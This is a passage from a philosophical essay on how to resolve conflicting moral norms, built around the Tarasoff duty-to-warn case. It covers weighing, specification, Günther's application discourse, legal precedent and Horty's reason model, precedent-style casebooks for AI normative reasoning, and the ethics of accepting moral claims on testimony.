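> Weight of principle 1 relative to principle 2 = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

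In Alexy's formula, I stands for how serious the interference with a principle would be if the other one prevailed, W for the principle's importance in the abstract, and R for how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy scores a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. Reliability can be 1, ½ or ¼. Principle 1 prevails if the result is greater than 1.

Neither side in Tarasoff used such numbers, but the formula helps to show where they disagreed. Let principle 1 be the protection of the victim and principle 2 be confidentiality, and suppose they are equally important in the abstract. The majority might have scored the victim's death as serious and reasonably likely, 4 × ½ = 2, and the damage to the patient as moderate and conjectural, 2 × ½ = 1. The ratio is 2, so the therapist should warn. Clark thought psychiatrists were very poor at predicting violence and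 was sure that warnings would damage treatment, so he might have scored the two sides as 4 × ¼ = 1 and 4 × 1 = 4. The ratio is ¼, so the therapist should keep silent. Both calculations are correct, but the scores are only judgements that the judges had already made, expressed as numbers.

Clark opposed a duty to warn because he thought it would increase violence overall, not because he valued privacy above life. He argued that dangerous people would avoid treatment, hide their thoughts from their therapists, or lose the trust that therapy depends on. He also cited an estimate that psychiatrists confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act, and he expected the new duty to make this worse. The majority replied that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because other warnings might save lives. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what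 would happen if therapists had to warn, and evidence from clinics could do more to settle it than further moral argument.

Other conflicts can't be reduced in this way to a comparison of violence with violence. *On Apples and Oranges* discusses the objection that balancing compares things with no common measure. In a case about state regulation of commerce, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court likened balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. People do make such comparisons and often agree about them, but when they disagree, someone who relies only on weights can say little except that the other person has weighed badly.

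### Specification

Henry Richardson wanted a method that gives people more to argue about. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), Richardson proposed that when two norms conflict, we should make one or both of them more precise until they no longer do. A narrower norm counts as a specification of the original if it meets four conditions:

- It is the same type of norm, so that a prohibition, for example, remains a prohibition.
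- It stays within the original. In the case of a prohibition, any act that the narrower norm forbids is one that the original would also forbid if it allowed no exceptions.
- It adds substance by stating who, what, when, where, why, how or by what means.
- Everything it adds is relevant to the original norm.

Suppose the original norm is "therapists must not reveal what patients tell them in confidence". The specified version might add "unless disclosure is necessary to prevent serious violence to another person". The new norm is still a prohibition, and it forbids nothing the original allowed. It adds a relevant purpose for which therapists may speak. An exception for patients whose surnames begin with P would fail the last condition because surnames are irrelevant. The duty to protect people needs specifying too, perhaps as "a therapist who finds that a patient seriously threatens someone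 must take reasonable steps to protect that person, revealing no more than those steps require". Moore could then deduce what to do from the two specified norms without contradiction.

The three opinions in Tarasoff can be read as rival specifications. The majority imposed a duty on therapists who recognize a danger or should have recognized it. Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence. He thought it unfair to blame anyone for failing to make such an unreliable prediction, and he accused the majority of entering "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Clark wanted to keep to the exceptions in a California mental health statute. One let therapists inform law enforcement agencies to protect certain elected officials and their families, but none covered a private citizen like Tarasoff. All three proposals could meet Richardson's four conditions, so the conditions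 don't determine which one to adopt.

Richardson chooses between specifications by asking which one makes our norms as a whole support one another better. This applies Rawls's reflective equilibrium to the wording of a norm, and both sides in Tarasoff argued this way. The majority observed that courts in other states had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family of a contagious disease. It also noted that California's legislature had removed a patient's right to keep therapy sessions out of court if he was dangerous and disclosure was necessary to prevent harm. Clark replied that the statute on mental health protected the confidences of committed patients, who were the most dangerous, and that it would be odd to give less protection to patients who were less dangerous. The justices could examine and answer these arguments, which they could hardly have done with a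 bare report of weights, but they still disagreed.

Specification may also depend on unstated weighing. Therapists may reveal a patient's plan to kill but not his plan to leave his wife, and the obvious explanation is that a life matters more than a marriage. Beauchamp and Childress accept this and use both methods. Richardson has criticised them for it because he thinks reasons about how norms fit together should replace appeals to weight. He can say that confidentiality is meant to help patients get well, which does not require the therapist to help conceal a murder. That explains why there should be an exception for Poddar, but not how serious or probable the violence must be. A therapist would probably have to settle that by weighing.

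*Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) discusses specification as a way of keeping a stable connection between an ethical theory's foundations and its implications for particular cases. A therapist who wonders why an exception exists can trace it back to the rule on confidences. But each of the three incompatible specifications can also be traced back to that rule, so this does not show that a specification is correct.

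### Whether specified principles differ from casuistry

In *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, Beauchamp (2003) accepts that principles like "one ought not to inflict harm" are too general to settle practical problems and need supplements such as paradigm cases, empirical data and the experience of organizations. He and Childress made specification part of their method, and the philosopher David DeGrazia named the resulting approach specified principlism.

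Casuists asked what specified principlism added to their own practice. In 2000, Carson Strong argued that nobody had shown it resolving detailed clinical cases, and that it gave little practical help to anyone who tried to use it that way. The Tarasoff case gives him some support, since three specifications were available and the principles themselves gave no basis for choosing among them. Beauchamp can reply with his earlier argument that casuists also need norms to tell which comparisons between cases matter.

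The majority's opinion shows how similar the two methods have become. Besides the cases of contagious disease, it cited one in which a hospital agency had placed a mental patient on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's past. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her, and a court held the agency liable. The majority also imagined a therapist whose patient planned to assassinate the President, and doubted that anyone would excuse the therapist's silence because predictions are uncertain. A casuist and a specified principlist would cite the same cases and reach the same verdict. The casuist can say that these comparisons decided the case and that the sentence about reasonable care merely sums them up, while the specified principlist can say that the comparisons tested that sentence.

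The specified principlist would leave later therapists a new norm, which they must follow unless they can justify revising it, whereas the casuist would leave them another settled case, and they must work out how closely their own patients resemble Poddar. A therapist who took no part in the discussion can apply the norm without knowing much about Poddar, but she needs the details of his case to compare her patients with him.

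### Günther's application discourse

In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, the German legal theorist Klaus Günther argues that most objections to principles are objections to how people apply them. He therefore distinguishes justification discourses, in which people ask whether a norm is valid, from application discourses, in which they ask which valid norm is appropriate to a particular situation.

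His reason is that the people who justify a norm cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. *Uma concepção normativa de coerência para uma teoria discursiva da argumentação jurídica* (Günther, 2000), a translation of a 1989 article, begins with an ideal that Günther calls the perfect norm. If people had unlimited knowledge and infinite time, they could examine every case in which a norm would ever apply, and how it would affect everybody's interests in each. A norm that passed this test would regulate its own application, and nobody would have to deliberate about it again. Real people can only ask whether everyone could accept the norm's effects in the circumstances common to every case where it applies. For the rule on confidences, those circumstances are roughly that someone has confided in a therapist and relies on his silence.

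Günther denies that foreseeable conflicts with other norms make a norm invalid. Everyone knows that "keep your promises" will sometimes conflict with "help people in an emergency", and nobody rejects either norm for that reason. But we can reject "break a promise whenever it benefits you" without looking at any particular situation, because acting on it always harms the person who was relying on the promise. Keeping a promise conflicts with helping in an emergency only in some situations, and people have to deal with the conflict when it arises.

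In Günther's example, X has promised to go to Smith's party and then hears that Jones, one of his best friends, is ill and needs him. If X decides to go because he promised, Jones can ask why X considered the promise but not the illness. X then has to justify his selection of facts, which he can't do by proving that promises are binding or that what he said to Smith was a promise.

An application discourse about Moore's case might go like this:

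1. The participants accept that both the rule on confidences and the duty to help people in danger are valid.
2. They describe the situation as fully as they can. A patient has confided in his therapist. He has threatened a woman whom the therapist can identify, she is abroad and knows nothing of it, the police have released him, and he may abandon treatment if the therapist speaks.
3. They look for every valid norm that bears on any part of this description.
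4. Anyone who wants to act on one norm must give reasons for restricting the others in this situation.
5. They interpret the norms so that they fit together. Günther suggests that the institution of promising was never meant to stop anybody from saving a life, and a participant could say the same of confidentiality.

The result might be that Moore should protect Tarasoff and reveal no more than he must. A specifier could reach the same conclusion, but for Günther it leaves the rule on confidences valid and unchanged. The next therapist has to start again from a full description of her own case, though she does not have to justify the rule again. Günther rejects the idea of justifying a separate norm for every situation, because people would then face each one with no moral norms to start from. He also denies that norms lose their binding force if they apply only provisionally, since anyone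 who sets one aside owes the others good reasons.

Habermas adopted the distinction in the early 1990s. It helped him answer critics who said that discourse ethics ignores context, because (U) was now needed only to test whether a norm is valid, and a separate principle of appropriateness governed its application. He also used the distinction to describe the division of labour between legislatures, which justify laws, and courts, which apply them.

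Alexy thinks that application discourse is not really separate from the justification of norms. Moral Soriano reports his objection in *¿Qué discurso para la moral?* that a statement such as "protect the threatened person even at the cost of a confidence" is a new norm. Somebody has to justify it, because it does not follow logically from either of the conflicting norms. Moral Soriano adds that coherence cannot guide the choice. Each norm coheres with one description of Moore's situation. A warning fits if we describe him as someone who can save a life with a telephone call, but silence fits if we describe him as someone about to betray a patient because of a notoriously unreliable kind of prediction. The participants could use a more substantial test of relevance to choose between them, but they would then be arguing about which norms to accept.

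Alexy also finds Günther's account of justification inconsistent, because Günther allows for limited time and knowledge but places no limit on who takes part. Real discussions are limited in all three respects, so Alexy thinks the important contrast is between real and ideal discourse.

Eriksen (2004), in *Democratic or jurist made law?*, makes the opposite complaint about Alexy. Eriksen says Alexy blurs the line between making laws and applying them by treating legal argument as a special case of general practical argument. Clark would have sympathized, because he thought only the legislature should decide whether therapists must warn. But the majority's account of its own work supports Alexy. It said that legal duties are not discoverable facts, and that calling something a duty expresses the conclusion that people should be liable. The justices then defended their conclusion on policy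 grounds, which looks very much like justifying a norm. Günther is right that Moore could be certain the rule on confidences was valid and still not know whether to follow it, but to tell him, the court had to justify something new.

### The case for fixed rules

Except for deduction, these methods require a lot of work from someone who may have little time and much to lose. Günther accepts that law cannot always work this way, because people need to be able to predict court decisions. A legal system therefore ranks its norms in advance to settle typical conflicts, even though the ranking will sometimes be wrong.

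Clark's dissent illustrates why predictability matters. A patient has to decide whether to speak before he knows how his therapist will judge what he says. If there is a firm rule of silence, he knows the therapist will keep it confidential. The majority's standard requires the therapist to estimate the risk of violence at every visit, and he may be sued if he guesses wrong. Clark expected therapists to protect themselves by giving too many warnings and confining too many patients. Mosk proposed a compromise that would have made it clearer when they had to act.

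Rules can also prevent special pleading. A therapist who dreads an angry patient can easily persuade himself that this patient's threat is an exception. If his clinic has already decided what counts as a serious threat, his colleagues can hold him to that standard. Even a crude rule may be worth having if people make fewer or less serious mistakes by following it than by judging each case for themselves.

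The philosopher Brad Hooker uses considerations like these to object to particularism. Suppose a stranger asks for our help today and promises to help us later, and all we know about her is that she is a particularist. She believes that having made a promise may give her no reason at all to keep it. A follower of Ross might also break a promise, but he would always count having made it as a reason to keep it. Hooker concludes that we would have less reason to trust the particularist, and that people would find it harder to cooperate in a society of particularists.

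Particularists reply that a follower of Ross is not very predictable either, because nobody knows how much weight he will give to a promise. In practice, patients trust a therapist who has shown himself to be discreet, and do not ask about his moral theory. Particularists can also take reliance into account. If a clinic has told patients that it keeps secrets, their reliance on this will usually be a strong reason to keep those secrets. Dancy says that the only remedy for special pleading is to look harder at the reasons and ask whether one's own case is really different from other people's. Rules do not prevent it, because a therapist who wants to avoid a scene can just as easily tell himself that the threat was not "serious" or that a warning was not "necessary".

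These replies work well between people who know each other. They are weaker for a new patient, who has to decide whether to confide in a therapist before seeing how the therapist judges. He has good reason to want a published rule. That rule would be a guide and need not be a standard, so a particularist can support it by giving up only principle abstinence.

### What each method takes from the original deliberation

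To deduce a verdict, a therapist needs only the text and the facts, but she can't get more from the text than it contains. Moore could deduce from the Medical Association's sentence that he was allowed to speak if necessary, but not that he had to.

Someone who balances considerations can learn from the text which ones count, but usually not how much. She has to decide the weights herself, unless the authors recorded how they chose between those considerations in earlier cases. Two therapists with the same handbook may therefore act quite differently.

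Specification also requires the reasons behind the text. A therapist can't tell whether an exception is relevant to the rule on confidences, or fits well with other norms, unless she knows what the rule is for. The people who first argued about the rule don't have to be there, as long as they wrote their reasons down. Richardson's later account of how communities create norms gives other people a larger role. Cruft (2023) notes in *Moral powers and the moral community* that the process ends with the moral community as a whole ratifying the new norm, so a therapist and a patient could devise one but not establish it alone.

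Günther's method requires both the reasons and participants, although not necessarily the original ones. The participants must be able to point to something in the present situation that the others have left out, as Jones did when he asked X about his illness. In Moore's case, Tarasoff had the best reason to ask such a question, but she was in Brazil and did not know that anyone was discussing her.

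## Precedent as a way to carry a decision forward

The Tarasoff decision came almost seven years after Tatiana Tarasoff's death. Lower courts in California then had to follow it, although their judges had heard none of the arguments. Lawyers call a decision that binds later courts a precedent. Most decisions don't become precedents, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened.

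In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond distinguishes two kinds of authority a decision can have. It has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the judges made it, such as the evidence and time they had, give good reason to think it correct. It has practical authority if later courts must follow it because the earlier court made it. Precedents have practical authority in common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, so later courts must usually follow even a decision they think was wrong.

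People seldom treat their own past decisions as binding. A nurse who told a patient's sister about his illness last year can decide that she was wrong and say nothing in a similar case this year. Institutions more often hold themselves to past decisions. The nurses at the clinic could do so by keeping a casebook alongside their handbook and agreeing that later nurses must follow its decisions. Casuists also reason from settled cases, but they don't have to follow a case they have come to think was badly decided.

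### Whether a precedent is a rule

On one view, a court that decides a disputed point of law makes a rule, much as a legislature does. In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property he holds for someone else. The recipient paid nothing and knew nothing of the wrong, and the court orders her to return the property. The court has then made a rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must give it back. Lawyers call such a ruling the *ratio decidendi* and distinguish it from the judges' other remarks, which are not binding.

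Judges rarely put the ratio into fixed words, so later courts must work it out. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling might cover drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lamond does not think this uncertainty refutes the view that precedents are rules. Courts have to interpret statutes too, and the rules they find in precedents may be vaguer than those in statutes.

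He thinks the practice of distinguishing is a more serious problem. Suppose a second recipient of trust property also paid nothing, but relied on owning it when she used it as security for a loan. The rule from the first case covers her, yet the court may distinguish her case, declining to follow the precedent because the facts differ, and let her keep the property. The new ruling must include all the factors in the old one, add at least one more, and be compatible with the result of the first case. Even a lower court may distinguish a higher court's ruling that it has no power to overrule. People usually want rules because rules make decisions predictable, so it is hard to see why they would let every lower court narrow a rule whenever it found a suitable difference.

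Defenders of the rule view have suggested limits on a court's power to add exceptions. Joseph Raz proposed that a court may add only the exceptions that the earlier court would have added itself. Others suggest that a court should presume that no exception is justified. Lamond replies that courts in practice observe neither limit. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, objects that Lamond misdescribes Raz's account in important ways, so Lamond's criticism may not count against every version of the rule view.

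Other legal philosophers think later courts must follow the earlier court's justification. This view easily explains why courts can distinguish a precedent, since its justification may not extend to new facts even if the words of the ruling do. But courts also distinguish a precedent when its justification still applies, if a new consideration outweighs it. Lamond adds that if the justification were binding, courts would have to extend it to every analogous case, whereas in practice they treat analogies as arguments they may reject.

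### A record of which reasons prevailed

In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Lamond proposes that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. The ratio lists the factors the court considered decisive. The other facts also matter because they show what those factors prevailed over.

The first recipient of the trust property acted in good faith, and the trustee had the legal power to transfer it to her. Both facts favoured letting her keep it, but the court decided that they did not defeat the beneficiary's claim. A later court therefore can't rule for a second recipient merely because she acted in good faith, since that would imply that the first decision was wrong. It can rule for the second recipient because of the loan, which the first court did not have to consider.

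It is less clear what a judge should do if she thinks the precedent was wrong from the start. She might look for any difference between the cases, such as that the first concerned jewellery and hers concerns land. Lamond answers that she must ask whether the difference gives her a better justification for ruling the other way than the facts of the first case did. If land raises no special considerations, she has to follow the precedent. Lamond assumes that judges can make such comparisons, but the legal philosopher Larry Alexander has argued that in general they can't.

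### Horty's reason model

John Horty, whose default logic fits the nurses' three ranked rules, has made Lamond's idea precise enough for a computer. His reason model uses these terms:

- A factor is a fact that favours one side. Each factor favours the same side in every case.
- A fact situation, X, is the set of factors present in a case.
- A reason is a set of one or more factors that favour the same side.
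- A rule, U → s, is a default with a reason U for the outcome s.
- A case is a triple ⟨X, r, s⟩, which records the facts, the rule the decider relied on, and the outcome.

Every decision ranks some reasons above others. Let V be a reason for the side that won and W a reason for the side that lost. The case ranks V above W, written W < V, if two conditions hold:

1. Every factor in W was present in X.
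2. V contains every factor in the reason U that the decider relied on.

The first condition means that the decider had W before her and still ruled for the other side. The second means that V is at least as strong as the reason that was enough to win. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also ranks the second above the first. The model requires only that later deciders not make a consistent collection inconsistent by adding their decision to it.

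In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty concludes that courts are best understood as generating "a social priority ordering on reasons" rather than as creating and modifying rules. No single person has to design this ordering. It accumulates one decision at a time, from many people who each consider only the facts before them.

### The clinic's casebook

The nurses' first entry could be the patient who threatened his neighbour. It has three factors:

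- C: the patient told the nurse in confidence.
- H: disclosure harms the patient.
- D: an identifiable person is in danger, as things stand when the patient speaks.

C and H favour silence, and D favours disclosure. The nurses decide to warn the neighbour because of the danger, so they write:

> Case 1 = ⟨{C, H, D}, {D} → disclose, disclose⟩

The entry ranks every reason for silence that was present below the danger: {C} < {D}, {H} < {D} and {C, H} < {D}.

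Some years later, another patient confides a similar threat to the new nurse. He has finished his treatment and is about to move away, so a warning would do him no harm. The facts of Case 2 are {C, D}. If the nurse kept silent, she could rely only on the rule {C} → silence, and her decision would imply {D} < {C}. But Case 1 already implies {C} < {D}, so silence would make the casebook inconsistent, and she must disclose. She doesn't have to know how the first nurses argued, or agree with them. She only has to notice that the reasons for silence are weaker than those already outweighed in Case 1.

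In Case 3, the person whom the patient threatened has since moved to another continent. This adds a new factor, P (the danger has passed), which favours silence. The facts are {C, D, P}. The nurse may keep silent if she relies on {C, P}, because this implies only that {D} < {C, P}, and no reason ranked in Case 1 includes P. She has then distinguished Case 1. She could not rely on {C} alone, since that would again imply {D} < {C}. She may also disclose, because that too is consistent with Case 1. Whichever she chooses will bind the next nurse.

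It matters which reason she writes down. If she thinks that the passing of the danger is enough by itself, she could rely on {P} and reach the same verdict, but her entry would settle more of the later cases. With these four factors, the danger can conflict with reasons for silence in seven ways:

| Reasons for silence that oppose the danger | After Case 1 | After Case 3, relying on {C, P} | After Case 3, relying on {P} |
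|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, harm to the patient, or both (3 situations) | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Confidence and the danger's having passed, with or without harm (2 situations) | Open | Keep silent | Keep silent |
| The danger's having passed, with or without harm, but no confidence (2 situations) | Open | Open | Keep silent |

The last row might include a patient who shouted his threat across the waiting room. Two nurses who agree completely about Case 3 can therefore bind their successors in different ways. Someone who inherited only a list of facts and verdicts would not know which entry each nurse meant to make.

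A casebook of this kind does not need the complete list of exceptions that particularists doubt anyone can write. Two entries settle at least five of the seven conflicts, and the newcomer can see which questions nobody has decided yet.

### Who supplies the factors

The model can compare reasons only after somebody has described the case as a set of factors. Case 1 doesn't help the new nurse decide whether a remark in the car park was a confidence. She also has to know what the factors mean. If she read D as "someone is in danger now", she would leave it out of Case 3. Case 1 would then not apply, and she could keep silent without having to distinguish Case 3 from it.

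Precedents may help with some of this. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version of the model with basic factors at the bottom, broad issues at the top and intermediate factors between them. At the clinic, "told in confidence" could be an intermediate factor, and earlier cases might show that a lowered voice supports it more strongly than a busy corridor counts against it. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon has argued that intermediate factors play no part in how precedents constrain later decisions. Even if Canavotto and Horty are right, whoever applies the precedents still has to notice the lowered voice.

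Real precedents are also less definite than the triples in the model. A triple records exactly which reason the decider relied on, but judges seldom state their ratio, so later courts reconstruct it. The more freely later deciders can reinterpret the rule in a case, the less it constrains them. For example, if a nurse may reinterpret Case 1 as based on the danger of *violence*, she is free to keep silent about a patient who plans to ruin his neighbour financially.

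Holists will object to the requirement that every factor favour the same side wherever it occurs. They may say that the thieving ward manager's confidence is a reason to report him. The model can't represent this, but it can add the thefts as a factor for disclosure and let them defeat the confidence. That would give the right verdict for what the holist considers the wrong reason.

The second condition on rankings can lead to wrong verdicts because it assumes that adding a factor to a reason never weakens the reason. If silence once prevailed because of a confidence alone, it must prevail whenever a confidence is joined by another factor for silence, provided that the other side has nothing new. Dancy denies the assumption, as in the case of the friends who minded bad playing less when the music was folk. A casebook on bars that followed Horty's model could require the friends to stay at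 home when they would rather go out. They could avoid this by listing "bad folk playing" as a separate factor, but only if they noticed the interaction before making the list.

Holism may also apply to the reasons for following precedent at all. *Reasons Holism and the Shared View of Precedent* argues that if the usual reasons for following precedent are genuine, each may favour doing so in some situations but not others. This threatens an idea about precedent that common law and civil law systems share. The chapter's solution is to treat these reasons as conventional. The new nurse could then have a reason to follow the casebook in every case because her clinic has a practice of following it, even if the considerations that originally justified the practice apply only in some cases.

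### When the first decision was wrong

A casebook can be consistent and still repeat a mistake. Suppose the first nurses had misjudged the threat and written {C} → silence as the rule in Case 1. The casebook would then rank {D} below {C}, and the new nurse would have to keep silent in Case 2 while a second person was in danger. She could disclose only if she found a new factor in favour of disclosure. Checking her decision for consistency would not reveal the error, and each later case that followed the first would make the mistaken rule look better established.

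The order in which cases arrive also affects the precedents. The first person to decide can rank the reasons as she thinks best, and those who come later can only fill in what she left open. If the clinic had met its first dangerous patient in a year when its staff were worried about gossip, its casebook might look quite different today, even if their values had been the same throughout.

On the other hand, a later decider who dislikes a precedent can sometimes escape it too easily. She is free to decide either way if the new case has any factor, however slight, that favours the side that lost and was absent from the earlier case. If "the patient is elderly" counts slightly in favour of silence, a nurse who never accepted Case 1 can rely on it to stay silent about a threat from an elderly patient. Lamond would tell her to consider whether the patient's age really justifies a different decision,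 but the formal requirement does not oblige her to.

Courts correct mistaken decisions by overruling them, but common law systems restrict this power. A court generally cannot overrule a higher one. To overrule its own earlier decision, it must at least think the decision wrong, and it must usually meet a further condition, such as the decision being plainly wrong. The nurses could give a similar power to a staff meeting and deny it to the nurse on duty, who has to decide quickly and may be afraid of the patient.

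It is harder to justify following a wrong decision until somebody overrules it. One familiar argument is that it is unfair to treat people in the same situation differently. Lamond accepts that this gives courts some reason to treat earlier decisions as law. But if the first decision was wrong, the first person may have received better or worse treatment than he should have, and Lamond does not think fairness requires repeating that treatment. People's expectations may provide a stronger argument, as they did for Justice Clark's firm rule of silence, but only if the patients know about the casebook.

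### Casebooks for AI systems

In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed using precedent to give machines information about norms. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes the approach as a hybrid modelled on how common law judges decide cases when constrained by earlier ones, and gives a robot childminder as an example application. She also presented the work, which by then included the philosopher Eric Pacuit as a collaborator, at a seminar, and her summary appears in the seminar's report, *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023).

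Suppose a father lets a child stay up past her bedtime because her grandmother is visiting, and the robot records the facts, the reason and the outcome. The next week the mother makes a bedtime decision about a thunderstorm. Neither parent has to write a theory of bedtimes, and if their decisions conflict, the robot can point out which two cases are inconsistent. The parents still have to tell the robot that a grandmother's visit is relevant.

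Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, also assume that what one ought to do depends on the strengths of reasons, but they use machine learning to estimate those strengths. A program with a weight for every reason can reach a verdict about combinations of reasons that nobody has considered. Horty's ordering leaves many of those cases open, which is a problem when a robot has to act at once but useful when parents would like it to ask them first.

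In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed supplementing language models' written constitutions with a collection of cases. Each case is a question someone might ask an AI system, accompanied by judgements about which answers would be appropriate. They described four steps for building the collection, using legal advice as their example.

1. They collected 33 initial cases, many from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users says that it sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be.
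2. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts considered five kinds of response, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and explained what made each appropriate or inappropriate. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, what data it collected and whether any of its users were children.
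3. They used GPT-4, which was then a recent OpenAI model, to vary the cases along the dimensions that the experts had named. In three versions of the game company's question, its advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or collect data and share it with the company.
4. They designed tasks in which members of the public rate each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. Participants can also correct the generated cases.

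The third step resembles a court's search for differences that would justify distinguishing a precedent. But the dimensions are not factors in Horty's sense, because they don't always favor the same side. The involvement of children, for example, might make a specific answer more valuable in one case and more dangerous in another. A holist should welcome this flexibility, but a rating does not record which reason prevailed. If most people give a refusal 2 out of 5, a system that later receives a slightly different question can't use the score to determine whether the difference matters. The lawyers' explanations in the workshops come closer to a ratio decidendi, although the researchers used them to generate new cases, not to rank reasons.

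A repository can also represent disagreement, whereas a court has to choose one outcome. If two communities' ratings differed widely, each could keep its own repository. Feng and colleagues expected the process to be portable between communities and between AI models, because it does not require training any particular model on the cases. An earlier version of the paper described the work as "an early attempt". At that stage, Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgements, and they presented a method for building the repository without measuring how a model behaves once it has one.

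Later work has tried to connect Horty's model with language models and working software. According to *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, a project description from Vienna's science and technology fund (WWTF), writing norms in a formal language by hand can be impractical, while machine learning leaves people unsure what a system has learned and makes its decisions harder to justify. The project, which Horty leads with Agata Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis, therefore combines language models with logic and legal reasoning. Chroust (2025), in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, examines the strengths and weaknesses of a version of the reason model with dimensions, which can record how serious a danger is as well as whether there is one. Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of stating a problem as logical rules so that a computer can find the solutions.

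Chroust writes about symbolic AI, in which a program reasons with explicit logical statements, so the thesis bears on how well the model works once somebody has coded the cases. A language model given the clinic's casebook would first have to code each new case itself from the patient's own words.

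## Accepting a principle on someone else's word

A new nurse usually believes her colleagues, though she could follow the clinic's casebook while thinking that the first nurses decided badly. When an older nurse says that it is wrong to repeat what patients say in confidence, the newcomer takes this to be true. Accepting a moral claim because someone else says it is true is called moral testimony. People learn most of their history and medicine this way without embarrassment, but many philosophers find it odd, or even wrong, for adults to learn how to behave like this.

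### What Eleanor lacks

The standard example comes from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor likes meat, but she has begun to see that there are moral questions about eating it. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend, because the friend is usually reliable. Hills notes in *Moral Testimony* (2013) that nobody would mind if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but people are uneasy about "pure" moral testimony, a moral claim given without reasons.

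Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she doesn't understand why. Suppose Eleanor finds a deer that a car has just killed. She may eat it if eating meat is wrong because of how farmers treat animals, but not if it is wrong because animals are not ours to eat. What her friend told her is consistent with both reasons, so Eleanor would have to ask her.

Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason it is true, and let p′ and q′ be a similar claim and its reason. Someone who understands why p believes that p is true because of q, and in the right circumstances can:

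1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude that p from the information that q;
4. conclude that p′ from the information that q′;
5. give q as the explanation when she knows that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when she knows that p′.

A bare principle conveys more of these abilities when p is a verdict about a particular act than when p is the principle itself. Suppose p is the claim that it would be wrong to tell the patient's brother about the old conviction. The handbook's sentence, "keep what you are told in confidence", gives a reason for p. A new nurse who believes the sentence can draw the verdict from that reason and give the reason for the verdict, and she can do the same when a patient confides an illness instead of a crime. But she can't explain why confidences matter. If p is the principle itself, the handbook gives no reason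 for it, so she could at most follow an explanation if somebody offered one.

The nurses could print the reason too, but she might still not have all six abilities. Hills compares these abilities to practical skills such as swimming, which people seldom learn from an explanation alone. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) describe someone who knows from others that solidarity with fellow union members is a reason to strike now. She does not see why it supports striking despite the reasons against it, so she will have to ask again when the next dispute is slightly different.

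According to Routley's *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* (2024), Hills also thinks people need moral understanding to justify themselves to others. If the patient's brother asks why the nurse won't talk to him, she can say the handbook forbids it, but he may reasonably want to know why.

### Experts, credit and authenticity

Sarah McGrath explains the unease differently in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). She raises a problem for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that people can discover. If there are such facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Part of McGrath's explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecaster against the next day's weather, but Eleanor can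 check her friend's answers to hard moral questions only by doing her own moral reasoning.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that Eleanor has no independent check on her own judgement either, so McGrath's point gives her no reason to prefer her own judgement to her friend's. We also can't test other people's eyesight without relying on our own, yet we believe them when they tell us what they saw. To trust her friend, Eleanor needs only a reason to think her friend reliable on this question, and Sliwa thinks she lacks one because the question is controversial. If Eleanor had asked another sensible friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. Similarly, if some experts attribute a painting to Monet and others call it a fake, its owner can't settle the matter by asking one of them. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a related explanation,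 that people are suspicious of deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are.

But doubts about the informant can't fully explain why people won't defer on a moral question. Hills points out that they think "I should work this out myself" as well as "she might be wrong".

Hills's own explanation appeals to moral worth, which an act has when someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the dutiful one's act has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it is right. He means well, but he is responding to what he was told rather than to what makes honesty right, so she thinks his act lacks moral worth too.

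Sliwa's example is Sam, who sees a child drowning and can't decide whether to ruin his expensive new suit. He telephones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sliwa agrees that something is badly wrong with Sam, but she thinks the fault is his ignorance and that calling was the best available remedy. He would have been more to blame if he had refused to ask because he wanted credit for deciding alone. Jones and Schroeter also think that people can act for a reason they know only second-hand, which Hills denies.

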